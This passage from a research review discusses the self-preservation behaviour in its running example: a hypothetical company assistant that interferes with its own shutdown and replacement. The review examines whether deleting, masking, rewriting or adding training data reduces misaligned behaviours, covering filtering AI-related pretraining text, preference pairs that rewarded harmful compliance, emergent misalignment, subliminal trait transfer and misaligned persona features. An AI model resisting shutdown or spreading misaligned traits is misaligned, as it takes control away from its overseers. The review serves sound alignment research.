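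If the scores were right, deleting examples scored as favouring abstention would have made it rarer, and doubling their weight would have made it more common. The effects were weak and inconsistent, often no better than those of random changes, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Tests with other weights showed no consistent relationship between the size of the change and its effect. Most of Rosser and Lee's removals from OLMo 3's fine-tuning data also did no better than random removals.

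These results do not necessarily contradict those of Paulo and colleagues, who removed 20% of a dataset that had created the behaviour. Luo and colleagues changed a much smaller share of ordinary data, and the models may already have learned when to abstain during pretraining. The effect of deletion could have been too small to detect.

The same examples had a much larger effect when Luo and colleagues kept the instructions and rewrote the responses. Replacing the original responses with abstentions made the models abstain more often, and replacing them with direct answers made them abstain less often. Both effects were stronger than those from rewriting random examples, so the influence scores were useful for choosing which examples to rewrite.

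However, rewriting data, like swapping preference labels, doesn't test what the original data taught. If the company rewrote its highest-scoring stories so that the AI accepts shutdown, and the new assistant stopped interfering, the company would have found a way to fix the assistant. It still wouldn't know whether the original stories caused the problem.

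## What happened when suspect data were removed and models retrained?

Deleting suspect data and retraining has nearly eliminated an unwanted behaviour in some experiments and barely changed it in others. In most of these experiments, researchers trained only one model for each version of the data, so some of these differences may be due to the random seed. Even so, removal tended to work when the behaviour first appeared in the training stage the researchers changed, and to fail when the model had it before that stage.

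### Removing text about AI from pretraining

Tice and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the company's. Besides the models trained with and without text about AI, they trained two more on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AIs facing high-stakes decisions, and the AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the test questions but not in the other 1,503, so results on those 1,503 show whether an effect extends to new situations.

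The table shows the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned option. The post-trained models had no system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation).

| Training data | Covered questions | New questions | Covered, after post-training | New, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
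| Text about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Text about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

Before post-training, the model trained without the AI text chose the misaligned option 31% less often than the unfiltered model on the covered questions and 45% less often on the new ones. This is probably not because it knew too little about AI to understand the questions. A model that guessed would choose the misaligned option half the time, which would have pushed the rate up towards 50%.

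Some models tend to pick whichever option comes first, which may have exaggerated the gap. The unfiltered model did this most. Tice and colleagues asked every question with the options in both orders, so this tendency pulls a model's rate towards 50% and may account for part of the unfiltered model's 45%.

The researchers trained each model only once, because repeating the runs would have cost too much, and their main comparison has no control model trained with randomly chosen data removed. Their error bars show only the variation across eight ways of formatting the questions. They cite research in which training was stable across seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues found stability mainly in average performance. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that text about AI raised the misalignment rate, but nobody knows how much of the 14-point gap would remain if both models were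 retrained with new seeds.

Post-training narrowed the gap to about four points on the covered questions and five on the new ones. The gaps were wider, at 10 and 13 points, when the system prompt described the models as AI assistants. The filter's larger effect under that prompt fits the idea that pretraining text affects a model's predictions about how an AI will behave.

Adding text about misaligned AI throughout training had a small effect on the covered questions and none on the new ones. After post-training, that model was less misaligned than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. When they added such text only during midtraining, or only in a short stage after midtraining, misalignment rates on the covered questions were 67% and 74% before post-training and about 45% afterwards.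 Each model was trained only once, so chance could explain some of the difference between these two models and the one trained on the text throughout.

Adding text about aligned AI reduced misalignment much more than filtering did. This makes it a promising remedy, but its success is not evidence about where the original behaviour came from.

In one side experiment, they added public-domain novels, rewritten to include a kindly AI, to the midtraining data of filtered models. One was a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. These stories improved alignment much less than the documents about high-stakes decisions. Most of a novel is plot and scenery, and Huck's AI companion faces nothing like a shutdown. The company's 40,000 stories are much closer to its test scenarios, so this result is weak evidence against its suspicion. Kutasov and colleagues did reduce misaligned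 behaviour with new stories they wrote about well-behaved AIs.

### Preference pairs that rewarded compliance

In the OLMo 2 experiment, researchers could trace the behaviour to a single stage, preference training. The model almost never complied with harmful requests before that stage, but afterwards it did so 7.6% of the time when the request came with an instruction such as a word limit.

To find the preference pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 prompts on which preference training had turned a refusal into a harmful response. They ran both responses to each prompt through the earlier checkpoint and subtracted the average internal activity for the refusal from that for the harmful response. They averaged these differences to get a direction for the behaviour. They then did the same subtraction for the preferred and rejected responses in every preference pair, and ranked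 the pairs by how closely their directions matched the behaviour's.

The table shows the harmful response rate after the preference training was repeated with 30,000 of the 378,341 pairs altered. The other rankings came from a judge model that rated toxicity and from a gradient-based method.

| How they chose the pairs | Pairs deleted | Labels swapped |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| By internal activity | 2.9% | 1.7% |
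| By toxicity | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| By gradients | 5.8% | 2.5% |

Deleting the pairs that ranked highest by internal activity cut the behaviour by about 63%, and swapping their labels cut it by 78%. Both reductions are relative to a model that Xiao and Aranguri retrained on the unaltered data, so a difference between their training set-up and the original developers' can't explain them. Compared with the random controls, the reductions are 57% and 67%.

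Each condition has only one reported rate. The confidence intervals come from resampling the test prompts and leave out variation between seeds, but the random controls allow a rough estimate of it. Deleting 3,000, 12,000 and 30,000 random pairs gave rates of 6.8%, 8.2% and 6.7%. If random deletion makes no difference, these three runs and the unaltered one are four draws from the same distribution, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. The fall to 2.9% is about six times that standard deviation, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

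Deletion did not noticeably damage the model's mathematics or its ability to follow instructions. Swapping 30,000 labels lowered its score on a mathematics test from 72.5% to about 68%, but swapping random labels lowered it by about the same amount. A swap can therefore change a model in ways that have little to do with the suspect pairs, which is another reason to prefer deletion when looking for a cause.

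### Masking words instead of whole documents

Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, looked for the cause of emergent misalignment in individual tokens. They began with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, and scored each token in the training responses by how much the fine-tuning had raised its probability:

score = log p(token, after fine-tuning) − log p(token, before fine-tuning).

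They then fine-tuned a smaller Llama model on 6,849 of the same examples, but set the loss to zero for the 40% of response tokens with the highest scores. In a control run, they masked the same number of randomly chosen tokens. They repeated the procedure with two Qwen models and counted misaligned answers to eight questions unrelated to medicine.

| Fine-tuning | Llama (1 billion weights) | Qwen (1.5 billion weights) |
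|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All response tokens | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Random 40% masked | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Highest-scoring 40% masked | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Masud and Parvez report these as 23-fold and 36-fold reductions. The direction is clear, but the ratios are uncertain. Each model gave 800 answers, and the masked Qwen model gave only one misaligned answer, so a second would have turned the 36-fold reduction into an 18-fold one. Masud and Parvez also used only one seed per condition.

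The random mask is a weaker control than it appears. The highest-scoring tokens were mostly hard for the original model to predict, so masking them removed much more of the training signal than masking random tokens did. On unseen examples of bad advice, the masked Llama model had a perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely options for each token) of 12.5, compared with 6.3 after full fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that misalignment usually grows as a model fits harmful data better, so the masked model may have stayed aligned partly because it had learned less.

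Masud and Parvez reply that the loss of learning was selective. Compared with random masking, perplexity rose 3.7-fold on words of assurance and generality, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe", but only 1.3-fold on medical vocabulary. They suggest that the misalignment comes less from the wrong medical content than from its unwarranted confidence. The high scores of the assurance and generality words remained for Llama after allowing for how hard the words were to predict, but largely disappeared for Qwen. A better test, which they list as future work, would use a random mask that removed the same amount of loss.

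### Removals that did no better than chance

Rosser and Lee found that deleting suspect data mostly didn't work on the everyday habits of an assistant, although they had expected it to. They fine-tuned the midtrained checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 conversations and picked seven habits that were more common afterwards. These were using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, giving answers favourable to the Chinese government, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

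For each habit, the researchers ranked the conversations four ways, using a judge model, a probe, the model's internal activity and EK-FAC influence scores. They deleted the top 10% or 25% of each ranking, retrained, and compared the result with a model trained after a random deletion of the same size. For most habits, none of the rankings beat random deletion, but refusal was the exception.

Deleting 2,500 conversations chosen for their influence on the model's habit of validating feelings did not make the model do so any less. This is surprising because only 50 conversations in the full training set, or about 0.2%, contained "valid" along with a word such as "feelings".

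Rosser and Lee also tried fine-tuning a model only on coding problems instead of deleting data. The model acquired many of the same habits, including presenting both sides and leaning liberal. Its habits of using bold type and validating feelings were weaker, and refusal did not increase. They also report that removing the bold markers from the training data did not change the share of answers with bold type.

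The ranking methods may have been bad at finding influential data. To check, Rosser and Lee tried them on their mixture of risky financial advice and ordinary conversations, where they knew the source of the misalignment. They used each method to remove half of the 12,000 conversations.

| How they chose what to remove | Risky conversations removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7% |
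| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Internal activity | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Judge model | 5,837 | 0.0% |
| Known source | 6,000 | 0.0% |

The judge and the probe were clearly effective on this mixture. EK-FAC removed more of the risky conversations than the ranking by internal activity did, but left twice as much misalignment. Either it mattered which conversations remained as well as how many, or the two runs differed by chance.

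However, this positive control is much easier than the main experiment. The harmful data made up half of the mixture and all came from one source, and the ordinary conversations did not produce the behaviour. The control shows that the methods can find a large and distinctive cause, but they might miss a small or scattered one.

### Limits of the OLMo 3 result

Rosser and Lee approximated the real fine-tuning with a much smaller run. They used a 1% sample of the published data, without the longest conversations, and trained with LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. A judge rated 49% of the resulting model's responses as usable answers from an assistant, compared with 14.5% for the midtrained checkpoint and 98% for the published model. Data that have little effect in such a short run might matter more in a full one.

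The measurements were also imprecise, because each habit had only 100 test questions. If 60 of 100 responses show a habit, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, and the difference between two such models has a standard error of about 7. If targeted removal had beaten random removal by 10 points, the experiment would usually have missed it. A large effect would have been visible, as it was for refusal. Rosser and Lee do not report repeating the runs with other seeds, and variation between seeds would add to the uncertainty.

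Their judge may have looked for the wrong thing. They told it to ignore a conversation's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference and hedging. That could work for political leaning, but deleting every conversation that contains a stock phrase would be a simpler way to find what teaches a model to use it.

Readers raised other objections in the comments on the post. One tried a quick, informal replication of the bold-type experiment, with an AI model doing much of the work, and found that removing the markers helped if they were removed from the right conversations. According to this reader, the original experiment had changed only the coding data. The reader also found bold type in 69% of the midtrained model's answers, compared with 29% in the post, perhaps because the questions were different, and warned that the replication could be wrong in subtle ways. In another exchange,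 the participants came to agree that the study has no bearing on filtering pretraining data, which the company plans to do.

### Effects spread over all the data

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the failed removals. One is that fine-tuning does teach the habits, but nearly every conversation contributes a little. If all 25,000 contributed equally, deleting any 10% would remove a tenth of the effect, and no ranking could do better than deleting conversations at random.

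One result fits this explanation. The habit of presenting both sides declined at about the same rate in two series of runs in which more and more of the data was deleted, in the judge's order in one series and at random in the other.

However, a model trained on less data may show fewer of an assistant's habits because it had less training as an assistant. To test for this, an experimenter could replace the deleted conversations with ones from an unrelated source, keeping the amount of training the same. If the habit still declined in proportion to the amount of data removed, the original conversations probably contributed to it.

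The model trained only on coding problems is harder to explain this way. Its political leaning would have to come from thousands of faint cues in answers about code. This is possible, since whoever or whatever wrote the answers may have had a consistent style. One commenter compared the result to an experiment on "phantom transfer", in which a preference such as one for Catholicism survived the removal of every example that seemed likely to cause it. The commenter thought the responsible features were spread through the text in ways people can't interpret. Someone replied that an expert on Catholicism could probably see that every document slightly favoured it, in which case the features would be faint but interpretable.

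### Traits passed on by seemingly unrelated data

Data can also transmit a trait without any cue that a reader could find. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) made one model prefer owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too, an effect they call subliminal learning. Filtering the data by meaning could not prevent this, because the number sequences contain no reference to owls.

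The trait usually did not pass from one model to the other when they had different base models. A shared base probably matters because training one model to imitate the other's outputs then also moves its weights towards the other's, which changes behaviour unrelated to those outputs.

This limits how far subliminal learning can explain the OLMo 3 result. Coding answers could carry a liberal leaning in this way only if the model that wrote them had the leaning and also shared much of OLMo 3's training. An experimenter could test this by having an unrelated model write new answers to the same coding problems. If the habits still appeared after fine-tuning on the new answers, subliminal learning would not be the cause.

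The same concern applies if the company's training data include text written by earlier versions of its assistant. If an earlier version also resisted replacement, its answers to ordinary office questions might pass the tendency on, and removing the 40,000 stories from the new model's data would leave those answers in.

### Dispositions formed earlier and brought out later

Rosser and Lee think it more likely that the midtrained model already had most of the habits, as part of one or more assistant characters it had learned to imitate. Fine-tuning on almost any conversations would then bring out the character and its habits together, which would explain the coding result without any hidden cues.

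They tested it by making the midtrained model behave more like an assistant without further training. When they started its reasoning with "Okay," or counted only its usable answers, its behaviour moved closer to the fine-tuned model's on every habit, and on some habits the gap disappeared. In another test, they cut off the published model's responses just before a habit appeared and had both models continue them. The midtrained model mostly produced the habit too, except for refusing and validating feelings, which fine-tuning seems to have taught.

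Refusal is also the habit that deletion could reduce, as this explanation predicts. The explanation fits validating feelings less well, because fine-tuning apparently taught that habit but deletion mostly failed to remove it. Deletion may have failed there because many examples each contributed a little, or because the examples were ranked poorly.

The successful removals from fine-tuning and preference training fit the pattern. OLMo 2 almost never complied with the harmful requests before preference training, and the models that Masud and Parvez used gave no misaligned answers before fine-tuning. In both cases the behaviour appeared during the stage that the researchers altered.

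But even a behaviour that first appears in fine-tuning may draw on something the model learned earlier. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) looked for this earlier learning with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, each of which often corresponds to a recognisable subject or style. In four open models, fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice strengthened features for jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's restrictions), sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened features for refusal and safety.

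About a fifth of the selected features could make a harmless model misaligned when strengthened. Strengthening one feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Random features almost never had this effect. The selected features were already in the models before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning did not have to create a misaligned character from nothing.

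Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated such features, to find out what kind of text the features might come from. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and coercion, and sarcastic opinion pieces. The models' real pretraining data are not public, so the researchers used an open collection of web text as a stand-in. They did not remove any data or pretrain any models. A model may not have learned a feature from the documents that activate it.

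They did test whether fine-tuning on such documents could cause misalignment. Models trained on human-written documents, tidied up and paired with suitable prompts, gave misaligned answers at most 4.6% of the time, and the model with that highest rate was incoherent in 32% of its answers. Misalignment reached 10.4% in Gemma 3, with far less incoherence, after training on new prompts and responses that another model wrote using the same documents as inspiration. The same procedure with random documents gave 4.0%. Both the subject of the documents and the form of the text therefore mattered. All of these runs used a single fixed seed.

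Text similar to the human-written documents may still have had an effect in pretraining, even though those documents failed in fine-tuning. A few hundred examples of villains in fine-tuning might add little to a character the model had already learned from millions of pages. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach such a character to the assistant's role, and that the synthetic examples are an efficient way to point the model to it.

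If this is right, filtering out text about AI would remove only some of the material, because text about human villains would remain. Consistent with this, Tice and colleagues also found that adding text about well-behaved AIs to pretraining did not protect their models from emergent misalignment after later fine-tuning on harmful data. This evidence is weak because they added text about AI and did not remove text about human villains.

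### Why a failed removal doesn't rule out the suspect data

If the assistants trained without the stories in the company's experiment had still interfered in 29% of the scenarios, the stories would not have been necessary for the behaviour, but they might have helped to produce it.

One possibility is that the behavior is overdetermined, meaning that several parts of the data would each have been enough to produce it. An assistant might learn to resist just as effectively from news reports about rogue AI as from the stories. Removing only one of these sources would then change nothing, as with the novels and film scripts in the earlier example.

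The other possibility is preemption, in which one source produced the behaviour and so kept another from producing it. This can easily happen in training, because a model learns less from text it already predicts well. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of p, training pushes up that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose the stories come early and the reports come late. By the time the model reaches the reports, it might already give a probability of 0.9 to the word that has the AI resist, so the push is proportional to 0.1. Without the stories, the probability might be 0.1, and the push from the same report would be nine times as large. The retrained assistant would then learn from the reports what the original had learned from the stories.

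Comparing the final models can't distinguish these two cases, because removing the stories makes no difference in either, but comparing checkpoints might. If the original run produced interference a tenth of the way through training, before most of the reports appeared, while the run without stories produced it only after halfway, then the stories were the source in the original run and the reports were a backup. This distinction matters for explaining the original assistant but much less for preventing the behaviour, since the company would have to remove both sources either way.

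The company has to vary both sources to detect either case. The table shows four possible sets of results, and each figure is an average over several seeds.

| All data | Without stories | Without reports | Without either | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 30% | 2% | The stories are necessary and the reports aren't |
| 30% | 29% | 30% | 2% | Either source is enough |
| 30% | 2% | 2% | 2% | Both sources are necessary |
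| 30% | 29% | 30% | 29% | Neither source is necessary, even jointly |

An experiment that removed only the stories would give 30% and 29% in both the second and fourth rows, although the stories could produce the behaviour in one case and may be irrelevant in the other.

Even the fourth row doesn't prove that the stories had no part, because something outside both groups, such as the villains in ordinary fiction, might have been enough without them. A weaker test than necessity is whether removing the stories from some smaller set of data makes a difference. The stories pass this test in the second row, because removing them makes a difference once the reports are gone. A preempted backup would also pass, so the test identifies data that could produce the behaviour, not only data that did.

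### Adding data back

To test whether the suspect data were sufficient to produce refusal, Rosser and Lee started from a model without the behaviour and added the data. A model they trained only on coding problems refused no more often than the midtrained checkpoint. When they added the quarter of the full dataset that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal, refusals returned, and the model refused more often than the one trained without the top 10%.

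Together with the successful deletion, this is good evidence that some of those conversations teach refusal. But a quarter of the dataset is more than 6,000 conversations, and the paper does not report adding back a random quarter, which would also have contained some refusals. The result therefore shows that the selected quarter was enough, but not that the ranking picked out the right conversations.

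Sufficiency always depends on the rest of the data. In the table, the column without reports is also a sufficiency test for the stories, because it shows the result of adding them to data that contain neither source. If both sources are necessary, as in the third row, the stories fail this test.

The effect of adding suspect text also depends on the data it is added to. Tice and colleagues added synthetic text about misaligned AI to web text that already contained plenty on the subject, and on new questions the rate stayed at 40%. The web text may already have taught the model most of what the synthetic text could. Adding the synthetic text to the filtered data would be a more sensitive test. The company likewise learns little by adding another 40,000 shutdown stories to its full dataset. It should add the original stories to a dataset that has no shutdown stories, and add the same amount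 of other fiction in a control run.

### Removing groups together

If the company suspects five groups of data, it can keep or remove them in 32 combinations, and it needs several seeds for each. It can save runs by removing all five first. If the behaviour remains, probably no combination of the five is necessary for it, unless some of them had been suppressing it. If the behaviour disappears, the company can add the groups back one at a time to find any that are enough on their own to restore it.

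Xiao and Aranguri tried removing groups of preference pairs from OLMo 2's training data. Twenty language models had written the responses in these pairs, and some had written an unusually large share of the preferred responses in the highest-ranked pairs. Deleting every pair with a response from any of the four worst models reduced the harmful rate to between 1.2% and 3.3%, depending on how they ranked the pairs. The largest reduction, about 85%, was greater than any they got by deleting or swapping individual pairs.

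That removal took out at least 92,000 pairs, about a quarter of the data, and Xiao and Aranguri give no result for a random deletion of that size. Their random deletions of up to 30,000 pairs had little effect, so size alone probably doesn't explain the 85% fall. Because they didn't remove the four models' responses separately, the result doesn't show whether one of the four was responsible for most of the behaviour or whether each made up for the absence of the others.

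Removing several groups together also requires a larger random-removal control. The company's five groups might contain a few hundred million tokens in total, so the control would have to remove the same number at random.

### Restarting earlier

Removing suspect data jointly or adding data back can only test data that come after the point where training restarts. The company's two designs showed that a late restart tests only whether the last copies of the suspect data were necessary, while a restart from before the first copy tests all of them.

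When Rosser and Lee restarted from a checkpoint before midtraining, the improvement was clearest for validating feelings. Training on coding problems alone also reproduced less of the full set of habits from that checkpoint than from the later one. Both changes would be expected if midtraining had supplied part of the behavior that remained when they removed data and retrained from the later checkpoint.

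But the earlier checkpoint was a poorer base for an assistant. It needed four times as much fine-tuning before it behaved like one, and the models that showed less of a habit often scored lower as assistants too. Some of the reduction in habits may therefore have come from the models being worse assistants, not from the missing conversations. Rosser and Lee could have avoided this problem by removing the related conversations, repeating all of midtraining and then fine-tuning as before, but midtraining used 100 billion tokens. Their test needed less compute because it skipped midtraining, but that also removed everything else the models would have learned there.
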